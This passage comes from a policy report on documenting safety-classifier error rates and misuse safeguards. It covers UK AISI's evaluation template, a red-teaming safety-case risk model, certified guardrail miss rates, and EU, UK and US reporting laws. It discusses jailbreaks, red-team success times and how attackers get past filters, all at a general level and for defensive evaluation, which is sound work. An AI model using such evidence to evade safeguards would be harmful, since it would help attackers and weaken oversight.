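The operator would also have to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true recall of 85%, to a test with 200 abuse images. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 90% by luck. A limit of one or two scored attempts per release would prevent most of this inflation.

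A test set drawn from NCMEC's cases would favour OpenAI's classifier, which was trained on data from those cases, over one trained on British police data. If NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation each ran a test server, every classifier would be tested on at least one unfamiliar collection. The results from that collection would probably be more useful to an adopter, whose users will not be uploading images from either archive.

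## The UK AI Security Institute's template for safeguard evaluations

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The document recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards have to prevent, then collect evidence that they do, and finally argue that the evidence is good enough. It comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. Developers' cards for safety classifiers usually start with a test and report the score instead.

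A misuse safeguard is a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Examples include safety classifiers, training the model to refuse, and banning accounts. The institute wrote the template for developers of the most advanced models, but a company that sells a single filter could follow the same steps.

### The five steps

According to UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a summary of the paper, a developer should work through these steps in order:

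1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. It also records which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Describe the safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access to the product from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope.
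3. Document the evidence. This can include red teaming of single safeguards or the whole system, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. The institute considers it important that third parties gather the evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment. The developer writes down how it will retest the safeguards after release, since new jailbreaks may defeat them.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer justifies in writing why the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute suggests showing this justification to third parties for criticism and possibly publishing a redacted version.

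An F1 table would be one item of evidence in the third step.

The institute's own research shows why the fourth step matters. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that had finished its red teaming in January would have had good reason to repeat it. Monitoring real use can also reveal problems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's flags on its own conversations have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

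### One biology filter, documented in two ways

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for biology students, with a filter that blocks answers that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An ordinary model card might contain this table.

| Test items | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 harmful and 500 acceptable answers | 92% | 8% | 0.92 |

If the company followed the institute's steps, it might write this instead.

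| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The safeguards must stop someone with no training in biology, who has three months and $30,000, from getting detailed help with any pathogen on our list. We assume that this person can't steal the model. |
| Safeguards | The filter checks every answer before the user sees it. We verify users' identities and ban anyone with three blocked answers. We retrain the filter weekly on new jailbreaks. |
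| Evidence | Twenty outside red teamers spent 40 hours each on ten target questions in English. One got a detailed answer to one question after 22 hours, and another got answers to three after 35 hours. The filter caught 460 of 500 harmful answers in a fixed test set. It wrongly flagged 100 of 50,000 acceptable answers from ordinary use. |
| Reassessment | We pay for reports of jailbreaks all year. We repeat the full test every three months and whenever we change the chatbot's underlying model. If anyone gets answers to more than five questions, we will fix the weakness or suspend the service within a month. |
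| Decision | We consider the requirement met for English and make no claim about other languages. An outside laboratory has reviewed this judgement. |

Nobody can tell from an F1 of 0.92 whether missing 8% of harmful answers is acceptable. In the longer entry, the company commits to a standard, so readers can dispute whether the company has met it. They would have good grounds to do so, because the red teamers had 40 hours each, a small part of the three months that the requirement allows an attacker. With two partial successes among twenty people, the true share of such people who would succeed could also be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A school in Mexico would also learn from the entry that it needs its own tests in Spanish.

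The third row adds a false positive rate to the institute's summary, which doesn't cover wrongly blocked content. The company's requirements would serve adopters better if they also limited these errors, for example to at most 0.5% of acceptable answers.

### From hours of red teaming to an estimate of risk

The company in this example still hasn't estimated how much danger remains. In May 2025, researchers from the institute and elsewhere published a method for doing so in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to show its chatbot adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this method as one of several possible approaches.

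Experts first write a set of requests that represents the help an attacker would need. Red teamers try to get answers from the guarded chatbot, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). A curve for each red teamer shows how many requests they had got the chatbot to fulfill after a given time. The developer combines the curves to estimate how long real attackers would need.

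The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The expected harm per year is:

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers will spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this harm with the guarded chatbot and with no chatbot, and the difference is the risk the chatbot adds.

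In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time. If a novice makes Q requests a day to an unguarded chatbot, r requests take r / Q days. With safeguards, the same requests take r / Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each has a 5% chance of success if they complete the necessary work and no chance otherwise. The work takes 180 days without a chatbot and 30 days with an unguarded one, and red teaming suggests the safeguards add 60 days.

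| | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 180 | 5% | 0.05 | – |
| Unguarded chatbot | 30 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Guarded chatbot | 90 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The safeguards remove about 73% of the risk that the chatbot would add without them. Whether the remaining 0.15 successes per year is tolerable depends on the damage each would do.

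A classifier's documentation would have to supply E(r). The other inputs come from experts on the threat and from tests of the unguarded model's capabilities. Neither an F1 score nor a success rate per attempt can replace E(r), because neither measures how long an attacker needs.

Adopters would also need to know which safeguards produced the delay. Clymer and colleagues assess account bans separately. Instead of banning red teamers during the main test, the developer adds the time they would have lost to each ban. Suppose 40 of the 60 days in the example come from bans. A company that licenses only the filter, for a service without accounts, gets the other 20 days, so an attacker needs 50 days. If 45% of novices would spend that long, the chatbot adds 0.40 successes per year instead of 0.15. The company could not have worked this out from the total of 60 days. The Frontier Model Forum (2025),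 an industry body, sees a use for testing safeguards both one at a time, which locates weaknesses more precisely, and together, which gives a clearer picture of how the system will behave in use.

The reliability of E(r) depends on the red team and the requests, so the developer has to defend several claims about the test in the safety case: that the requests represent what attackers would ask for, that the safeguards tested were no stronger than those in use, and that the red teamers were more competent than novices and at least as well equipped. As evidence for the last claim, the hypothetical developer hires people who have evaded safeguards before, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

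The argument also depends on how fast the developer reacts. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, a period that Clymer and colleagues chose arbitrarily. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still had work to do, so a one-month response would have been fast enough. But Meta can't repair the copies of Llama Guard 4 that adopters already run, so an adopter of a downloaded classifier would need its own plan for retesting and replacing it.

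Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement. The method also suits only some uses of safety classifiers, because it assumes that attackers need many answers over several weeks. A threatening message does harm as soon as it gets through. For such content, recall and prevalence are enough to estimate the number of misses.

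### What other proposals ask for

The institute's template is for developers to fill in. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers should show to outside evaluators and sorts information about safeguards into three levels of disclosure.

| Level | Information about safeguards |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lists of safeguards, types of incident and known vulnerabilities |
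| Substantial | Precision, recall and other performance figures for classifiers, filter thresholds, and the design of filters and refusal rules |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the classifiers, and safety datasets that include attack prompts |

These levels suit an evaluator who has promised secrecy, but they would be a poor guide to what a developer should publish. Precision and recall are on the same level as the design of the filters, although they would help an attacker much less. OpenAI has already published precision and recall for its biology monitors. For test results in general, the "substantial" level includes the method, the sample size, confidence intervals and how much of the relevant range of cases the test covers. Adopters need those details as much as evaluators do.

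Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of a model's behaviour. Anthropic points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests someone built. The same is true of classifiers, as Llama Guard 3's much lower scores on Meta's later test set showed. However, Anthropic's focus is on whether a model responded correctly to a given input, such as a question about a drug dose. A model that always answers safely would pass such a test even if the filter behind it caught nothing, so the result doesn't give adopters the filter's error rate.

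The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, made a request closer to adopters' needs when it commented on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CDT (2024) asked NIST's AI institute to encourage developers to document how robust their guardrails are. It also asked for guidance on how developers should explain to companies building on their models the uncertainty about whether test results apply to those companies' products. NIST released a second draft for public comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. It covers the misuse of general-purpose models, and a classifier's errors are only part of that subject.

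Vendors may also cite international standards. Anthropic reports that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. This may reassure customers about how Anthropic governs its work, but they can't use it to work out a classifier's recall or false positive rate.

### Certificates for the rate of missed attacks

A developer can also offer a statistical guarantee. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) examines companies that turn a general-purpose model into a safety classifier by writing instructions for it. Many such models return only "block" or "allow", and Anthropic's developer interface doesn't return the probabilities that an adopter could turn into a score. Without a threshold to adjust, the company has to control the error rate by choosing its instructions.

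The company sets a limit on the share of attacks it will let through. In the simpler of the two methods, software writes a pool of candidate instructions, and the company tests each candidate on attacks the software has not seen. It calculates the highest missed-attack rate compatible with each result and rejects the candidate if that rate exceeds the limit. From the remaining candidates, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages. If none qualifies, the method returns nothing. The 1% limit that follows from 300 failed attacks in a row is the simplest case of the same calculation.

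Suppose the limit is 2%, and a candidate misses 10 of 1,000 attacks. With 95% confidence, its true miss rate is below about 1.7%, so it qualifies. But if the company tried 20 candidates, one might do well by luck, so the method requires more confidence in each. The upper bound for 10 misses then rises to about 2.2%, and the candidate fails. An adopter who receives a certificate should therefore ask how many candidates the company tried.

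Jawad and colleagues tested their methods on four datasets covering hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential information. In a final test on attacks they had held back, the missed-attack rate consistently stayed within the limit.

The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. Attackers undermine this assumption whenever they change their methods after being blocked. The calculation would be more trustworthy for false positives, because people with harmless questions are not trying to defeat the filter. A developer could test 50,000 ordinary messages and certify a maximum false positive rate for similar traffic, which would help adopters plan their review teams.

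### Recommendations and actual practice

UK AISI asks developers to use its template and share their experience. It consulted developers while writing the principles, and by September 2025 it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis. This does not show that any of these companies has filled in the template, and the developer in the safety case is hypothetical.

Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it aims to build safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that some developers and outside researchers had begun exploring structured documentation for safeguard tests.

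Some of Anthropic's published work resembles parts of the institute's process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. This is close to the form of a safety case, though the report covers misalignment rather than the errors of a filter.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a closer parallel to the fourth step. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It set a deadline of January 2027 and explained how it would judge success, then announced in October that it had met the goal. A customer can check a commitment like that, but the goal concerns how well Anthropic can attack its own classifiers. A reassessment plan also needs to specify what result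 would make the company repair or withdraw a classifier.

### A full report for evaluators and a summary for the public

Developers can object that such reports cost too much. The institute calls its template lightweight, and filling it in should take little work for a developer that has already done the tests. The continuous red teaming in the safety case is far more expensive, since it may require paying skilled attackers for months. That expense is reasonable for a filter against biological weapons but excessive for one that catches rude comments. Outside evaluators also take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with evaluators and follow common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating terms.

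The other objection is that a full report would reveal too much. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators with access to a classifier would learn how to get past it, and that a leak could help attackers. They recommend temporary accounts, records of which files an evaluator opened, and confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds commercial sensitivity as a reason not to publish everything. Anthropic has instead begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its findings.

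This arrangement protects secrets, but the public then has to trust that the evaluator is free to criticise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of the August report. The reviewers wrote it for METR under an earlier agreement and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They also call the review relatively lightweight.

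Those disclosures are valuable because a developer with a veto could let the public see only favourable reviews. The time available matters too. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the summary, evaluators should state what they saw, how long the work took and who could have blocked publication.

Adopters need more information than the public does but usually can't get the access an evaluator has. UK AISI allows different parties to see different details of the safeguards, and a developer could extend this to the whole report. For the invented biology filter, the company might divide the information like this.

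| Step | Public | Adopters, in confidence | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Full text, without the list of pathogens | The same | The list of pathogens |
| Safeguards | Types of safeguard and the share of ordinary traffic flagged | How much each safeguard contributes | Design and thresholds |
| Evidence | Red teamers' numbers, hours and successes, with recall and the false positive rate | Results by subject and language | Transcripts and the prompts that got through |
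| Reassessment | Test dates and the result that would trigger a repair | Notice of every change to the filter | Results of every retest |
| Decision | The conclusion, what it excludes, and the evaluator's opinion | Advice on uses it excludes | The full argument |

The public column includes the error rates but omits the material an attacker could copy. A shorter summary, saying only that an evaluator found the filter adequate, would be of little use to the school in Mexico. The evaluator would have judged the filter against the company's requirement, which covers English-speaking novices seeking help with pathogens, but the school also needs to know how often the filter will interrupt a lesson in Spanish.

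## Laws that require error rates to be reported

The UK AI Security Institute's template is voluntary, but the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online content, requires online platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. This requirement has applied to platforms run by all but the smallest companies since February 17, 2024.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

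Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to report at least once a year on "any use made of automated means for the purpose of content moderation". The reports must describe the tools, their purposes and any safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages.

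The duty falls on the platform, so a company that only sells classifiers to platforms has nothing to report under these articles. A platform's figures may not reveal much about any one classifier it has bought. Suppose a platform makes 90,000 automated removals by hash matching, of which 99.9% are correct, and another 10,000 with a classifier, of which 70% are correct. It can pool the two and report that 96.9% of its automated removals were correct. Another company that relied on that figure when considering the same classifier would badly underestimate how many wrong flags to expect.

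At first, platforms also chose their own format. The European Commission acknowledges that file formats, keywords, labels and categories varied between services. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a standard template, which became binding on July 1, 2025. The template has a quantitative part, which platforms publish as a spreadsheet, and a free-text part for describing the automated tools, their purposes and the safeguards around them.

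The largest platforms first used the template for the second half of 2025. They have two months after each period to publish, so their reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August. Other platforms' first full year under the template is 2026, and their reports are due by the end of February 2027. If a platform changes how it calculates a figure, it may publish a corrected version, but it must mark the new version clearly and keep the old one public for five years. That rule would have helped users of Perspective, whose scores changed without a changelog.

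### Several numbers that could all be called accuracy

Even in a common format, two platforms' figures are comparable only if both platforms measured the same thing. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, pointed out that the Act doesn't specify which data platforms should test on or whose judgement counts as correct. They also objected to interpreting accuracy literally, as the share of all decisions that are correct, because harmful posts are rare.

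An example shows how much the choice matters. A platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier removes 60% of the harmful posts and 0.5% of the acceptable ones, which comes to 6,000 correct removals and 4,950 wrong ones. A tenth of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and all of these appeals succeed.

| What the platform measures | Calculation | Result |
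|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions among all posts | 991,050 / 1,000,000 | 99.1% |
| Removals not reversed on appeal | 10,455 / 10,950 | 95.5% |
| Recall | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% |
| Precision | 6,000 / 10,950 | 54.8% |

The platform could defend reporting the first, second or fourth figure as its accuracy. The first is almost worthless, since a classifier that removed nothing would score 99%. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall because the Act is meant to balance users' freedom of expression, which precision reflects, with their protection from harmful content, which recall reflects.

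Figures based on appeals are attractive to platforms because they need no extra labelling. In its DSA reports for Facebook and Instagram, Meta has measured errors by the share of automated removals it later reversed. But most people don't appeal, so this measure can be far below the true share of wrong removals. In the example, 45% of removals were wrong and the platform reversed 4.5%. The measure also leaves out harmful posts that the classifier missed.

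Reversal rates can also mislead readers who compare languages. If a fifth of wrongly treated German speakers appeal but only a twentieth of wrongly treated Maltese speakers do, the reversal rate will be about 9% for German and 2% for Maltese. A reader might conclude that the classifier works better in Maltese, although it is equally bad in both. Smaller languages also produce few cases. If reviewers check 40 removals in Maltese and find four wrong, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 24%, so the platform should publish the number of cases next to the percentage.

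Appeals can still be informative when a platform gives enough detail about them. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* discusses a spike in Meta's enforcement actions, which could have come from a rise in harmful posts or from a system that had begun blocking innocent ones. Meta's total number of appeals stayed level over the period, but that alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The share of appeals that succeed can rise while the total stays the same, so a reader needs both figures.

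HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found that reports give moderation decisions, user complaints and automatic deletions as separate figures with no reference to one another, so readers often can't connect them. For example, a report might list 10,000 automated removals and 1,000 successful complaints. If the complaints also cover decisions made by people, between 0 and 1,000 of them could concern the automated removals, and the reversal rate for those removals could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

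### Measuring recall without labelling everything

Platforms can reasonably object that recall on live traffic is hard to measure, as it is for CSAM classifiers. In the example above, a random sample of 1,000 posts from the 989,050 left up would contain only about four of the 4,000 the classifier missed.

Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling, in which the platform groups posts by classifier score, labels more posts in the groups where misses are likely, and weights the results by group size. If 3,000 of the 4,000 misses were among the 20,000 posts that scored just below the threshold, a sample of 500 from that group would contain about 75 of them. In their simulations, this method estimated recall efficiently.

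The method works less well for harmful posts that the classifier rates as completely harmless. The other 1,000 misses are spread over 969,050 posts, and labeling 500 of them would probably turn up one miss or none. A platform could sort the posts with a second classifier that tends to make different mistakes. Even a recall estimate with a wide margin of error would be better than a precise figure for the wrong quantity.

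### Audits of the platforms' figures

Someone also has to check whether the figures are true. Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can compare a published reversal rate with the platform's own appeals records, which outsiders can't see. Zornetta (2026) considers the audit requirement one of the DSA's most significant innovations because critics have long called platforms' transparency reports public relations tools.

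An audit can confirm that Meta calculated a reversal rate correctly, but that rate doesn't measure precision, the share of removals that were correct. Measuring precision would require a new sample of removals, labelled by people who didn't know the platform's decision. Smaller platforms don't have to be audited.

Outside researchers can do some checking because the DSA produces several datasets about the same platform. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tests the consistency of Instagram's data and argues that a platform's processes should be evaluated together, since each affects the others. For example, if a platform makes its appeals form harder to find, its reversal rate will fall and its classifier will seem more accurate.

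### The EU's temporary rules on scanning messages

The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications would normally stop messaging services from scanning private messages. A temporary regulation from July 2021 exempted voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and attempts to groom children. Services that use the exemption must publish an annual report and send it to the Commission and their data protection authority. The report must include "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives) of the different technologies used" and the steps taken to limit errors.

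This requirement is more specific than the DSA's. Because services must report figures for each technology, they can't obscure a weak classifier's errors by combining them with the results of hash matching. But the wording doesn't specify the denominator of the error rate, which makes a large difference when abuse is rare. Suppose a service scans 100 million messages and flags 10,000, of which 2,000 are innocent. Those errors are 20% of the flagged messages but 0.002% of all messages scanned, and the service could truthfully report either figure. The regulation also doesn't require services to report missed abuse, so recall remains unknown.

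In its first report on the regulation, in December 2023, the Commission tried to judge whether the regulation was proportionate, meaning whether scanning found enough abuse to justify the intrusion on everyone else. It needed comparable error rates to do so, but companies had reported their data in different ways, and the Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient for a definitive answer. When the EU extended the regulation in 2024, it also provided for a standard reporting form, which the Commission adopted that November. The form should make later reports easier to compare.

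The extension ran out on April 3, 2026, before the EU had agreed on a permanent law. On July 9, the European Parliament adopted amendments that its *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes as providing a more limited exemption. Two weeks later, the EU allowed platforms to scan again, with an exception for encrypted messaging services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse* gives the new end date as April 8, 2028.

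The exception for encrypted services limits what we can learn from future reports. A classifier's error rates on unencrypted messages may not apply to encrypted ones, because offenders who take precautions probably prefer encrypted services. Scanning is also voluntary, so a law meant to protect children gives companies an incentive to avoid reporting embarrassing error rates by not scanning.

### The UK's minimum standards of accuracy

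The UK checks detection tools before the regulator can require anyone to use them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice ordering a platform or search service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. For child sexual exploitation and abuse, the order can cover private messages as well as public posts. To be accredited, a tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets on Ofcom's advice.

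Ofcom published its draft of the standards on May 8, 2026. Its *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out an audit of the developer's evidence under four principles.

| Principle | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Test results, good test data, consistent results, and checks against expert human judgement |
| Fairness | How it looks for bias and reduces it, how it processes data, and why the tool reaches its decisions |
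| Robustness | Secure development, stable performance over time, and resistance to attacks |
| Maintainability | Plans for updates, quality checks and customers' feedback |

Each principle has several objectives, and each objective has several questions. An auditor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive", 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. To pass, a tool needs at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective and 60 on each principle.

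The overall score, a weighted average of the scores for the four principles, must also be at least 60. This requirement is redundant because an average of four scores that are all at least 60 can't be lower than 60.

### What the audit questions cover

Ofcom makes the false positive rate a mandatory metric. It also published sample questions, and to answer them well, a developer would have to assemble most of what an adopter needs. To get full marks on the first question, a developer must have the results independently verified and break down false positives by content type, language and scenario where relevant. A developer who tested on limited data without a detailed breakdown would get 1 point.

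Other questions cover when errors are more common, how the classifier performs over time (Ofcom prefers studies longer than a year) and how features such as image resolution affect it. Another covers confidence scores for different types of content, and the evidence for it includes how the developer chose its thresholds. Few of the safety classifier model cards discussed so far would earn full marks on that question.

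The pass marks are less demanding than they look. The five sample questions on performance metrics are worth 25 points, so a tool can score 80% with full marks on four questions and zero on the fifth. If the final audit had the same five questions, a tool could score zero on the one about the false positive rate, and the draft scoring rules would not make it fail for that. An auditor would presumably object, but it would be safer to make that question compulsory.

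The threshold of 40 for bias is lower still. That objective has five questions, so a tool could pass it with two excellent answers and no evidence on the other three, provided its answers elsewhere on fairness were strong enough. Ofcom will also leave a question out of the score if the developer has a valid reason for lacking evidence, such as building the tool without access to the training data. This exemption is understandable for CSAM, which few developers can lawfully hold. But OpenAI and NCMEC found the gap in recall between racial groups in OpenAI's CSAM classifier only because they tested for it on real cases.

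### No maximum error rate

The draft standards require developers to measure the false positive rate but set no limit on it. Two tools with equally good evidence could both get full marks for that evidence, even if one wrongly flags 0.01% of acceptable images and the other 2%. On a service with ten million acceptable uploads a day, the first would produce 1,000 wrong flags daily and the second 200,000. The auditor might still mark the second tool down, because the developer must also show that it used the results to decide whether the tool suited its intended setting.

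Ofcom originally considered something closer to a numerical limit. In its December 2024 consultation, it proposed the audit for every tool and suggested independent performance testing as a possible second stage. An annex listed metrics for which Ofcom would calculate benchmarked thresholds. An assessor would have run all the tools in a category on the same data so that the results were comparable. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Ofcom had decided not to make these tests mandatory.

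Without the independent stage, each developer chooses its own test data. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in the UK, had asked for test sets with an explicit ratio of harmless to illegal content, and for tools to be tested on the same real abuse images. Videntifier, a hash-matching company, wanted a standard test database. Ofcom responded that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly, since they could process the data before or after the test to improve the results.

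That is a good argument against letting developers run a common test themselves, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the test too, which gives them even more room to make their tools look good. A closed server like the one proposed for CSAM classifiers would solve the problem, because developers would never handle the data. It would also bring back the expense and legal difficulty of independent testing.

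Ofcom plans to consider a tool's false positive rate again before ordering a particular service to use the tool, and may commission tests of whether it suits that service. This is the right stage to decide what errors are acceptable, because Ofcom doesn't know until then how common abuse is on the service and what happens to flagged users.

### Who would see the results

Developers send their test results to Ofcom, but the draft standards don't require them to publish anything. A company adopting a tool would therefore know that the tool had passed, but not its recall or false positive rate. The fairness principle requires that companies likely to use the tool can understand the reasons for its decisions, but they could understand those without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

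Accreditation could mislead people. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, and the Internet Watch Foundation suggested turning it into a publicly recognised certificate to encourage developers to apply. Ofcom says in its draft that accreditation does not mean it has approved a tool or endorsed its use. If vendors advertise the certificate anyway, a small platform could easily take it as proof of a low error rate.

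Ofcom did make one decision that favours adopters when it chose to accredit individual products. Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, had argued that Ofcom should be able to accredit hash matching in general. Two products can use the same method and have very different error rates, so adopters would learn little about either product if Ofcom accredited only the method.

Developers may also submit their DSA figures as evidence. Google suggested this, and Ofcom replied that such figures could be useful. An auditor would first need to find out whether a figure was precision, a reversal rate or something else, and whether it covered one tool or a whole moderation system.

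### How far the UK has got

The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on September 4, 2026. Ofcom needed the published standards before it could set up an accreditation scheme. Ofcom had already commissioned the consultancy PUBLIC to study how such a scheme would run, what it would cost and how long it would take.

Even with a scheme in place, there may be little to accredit at first. Ofcom said in May that suitable technology may not currently exist, and took no position on whether it does. Several respondents to the consultation doubted that existing tools understand context well enough, especially for terrorism, where the same video can be propaganda or news. Others, including X and the Open Rights Group, objected to scanning encrypted messages at all. Ofcom declined to exclude any type of technology from accreditation in advance,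 and said it would consider privacy when deciding on individual notices.

A different measure will probably affect many UK platforms sooner. On November 16, 2026, the government laid before Parliament a new code of practice on proactive technologies, along with amendments to four existing codes. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) explains that Ofcom recommends that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images, which is a task for classifiers. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes, so none can apply before January 2027.

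Murray's statement contains no maximum error rate and no duty to publish error rates. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, by the lawyer Smith (2025), criticised a related proposal on fraud and other illegal behaviour from Ofcom's 2025 consultation. Under the proposal, larger platforms would find out whether suitable detection technology existed and use it if it met Ofcom's criteria. Those criteria described an evaluation process but set no concrete parameters. Smith noted that human rights law requires rules affecting free expression to be clear and certain. Two platforms could follow the same process carefully and settle on false positive rates a hundredfold apart, and a user whose lawful post was blocked couldn't tell from the rules which platform had gone too far.

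A fixed limit on the error rate would also have disadvantages, because a limit strict enough for a platform with billions of posts could rule out every available classifier for a small forum that can review each flag. Ofcom could avoid this problem by letting each platform choose its own rate and requiring it to publish that rate. It could consider this in spring 2027, when it plans to consult on extending proactive technology to more kinds of harm.

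### Newer AI laws

Laws written for the most advanced AI models mention safeguards but none of the three most relevant ones requires a classifier's error rates.

| | What developers must report about safeguards | Error rates required? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | The safeguards in place, why they are adequate and their limitations | No | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
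| California's SB 53 | How the developer applies safeguards and assesses whether they work | No | The public, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | The public, with redactions |

The EU code, published on July 10, 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It comes closest to requiring evidence about attacks, because signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. The code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, and a developer that relies on such a filter would find it hard to show that it is robust without measuring how often attacks succeed. But the code doesn't prescribe a measure, and the full report goes to the AI Office, so an adopter might see only a summary.

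California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, and in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety. A developer could comply by writing that it filters answers about biological weapons and that outside experts tested the filter, without disclosing how often the filter lets a dangerous answer through or blocks a harmless question.

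New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

All three laws concern extreme risks from very capable models. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A filter against bioweapons addresses such a risk, but one against hate speech or sexual images does not. The laws also do not apply to a company that builds only a small guard model. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter Shieldstral is far smaller than the models these laws are aimed at, so an adopter has no statutory right to any of its error rates.

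## What published cards report and what outside tests found

Adopters with no legal right to see a classifier's error rates depend on what its developer chooses to publish. Checking several cards for the same items gives at least a rough measure of how much developers disclose.

### Six classifiers, nine items

The table below covers the documentation of six current safety classifiers. Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and OpenAI's CSAM image classifier appeared earlier in this report. The other two also apply policies that the adopter writes. NVIDIA released Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B in November 2025. Zentropi's May 2026 card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, describes a text classifier that answers "1" if any label in the policy applies and "0" otherwise.

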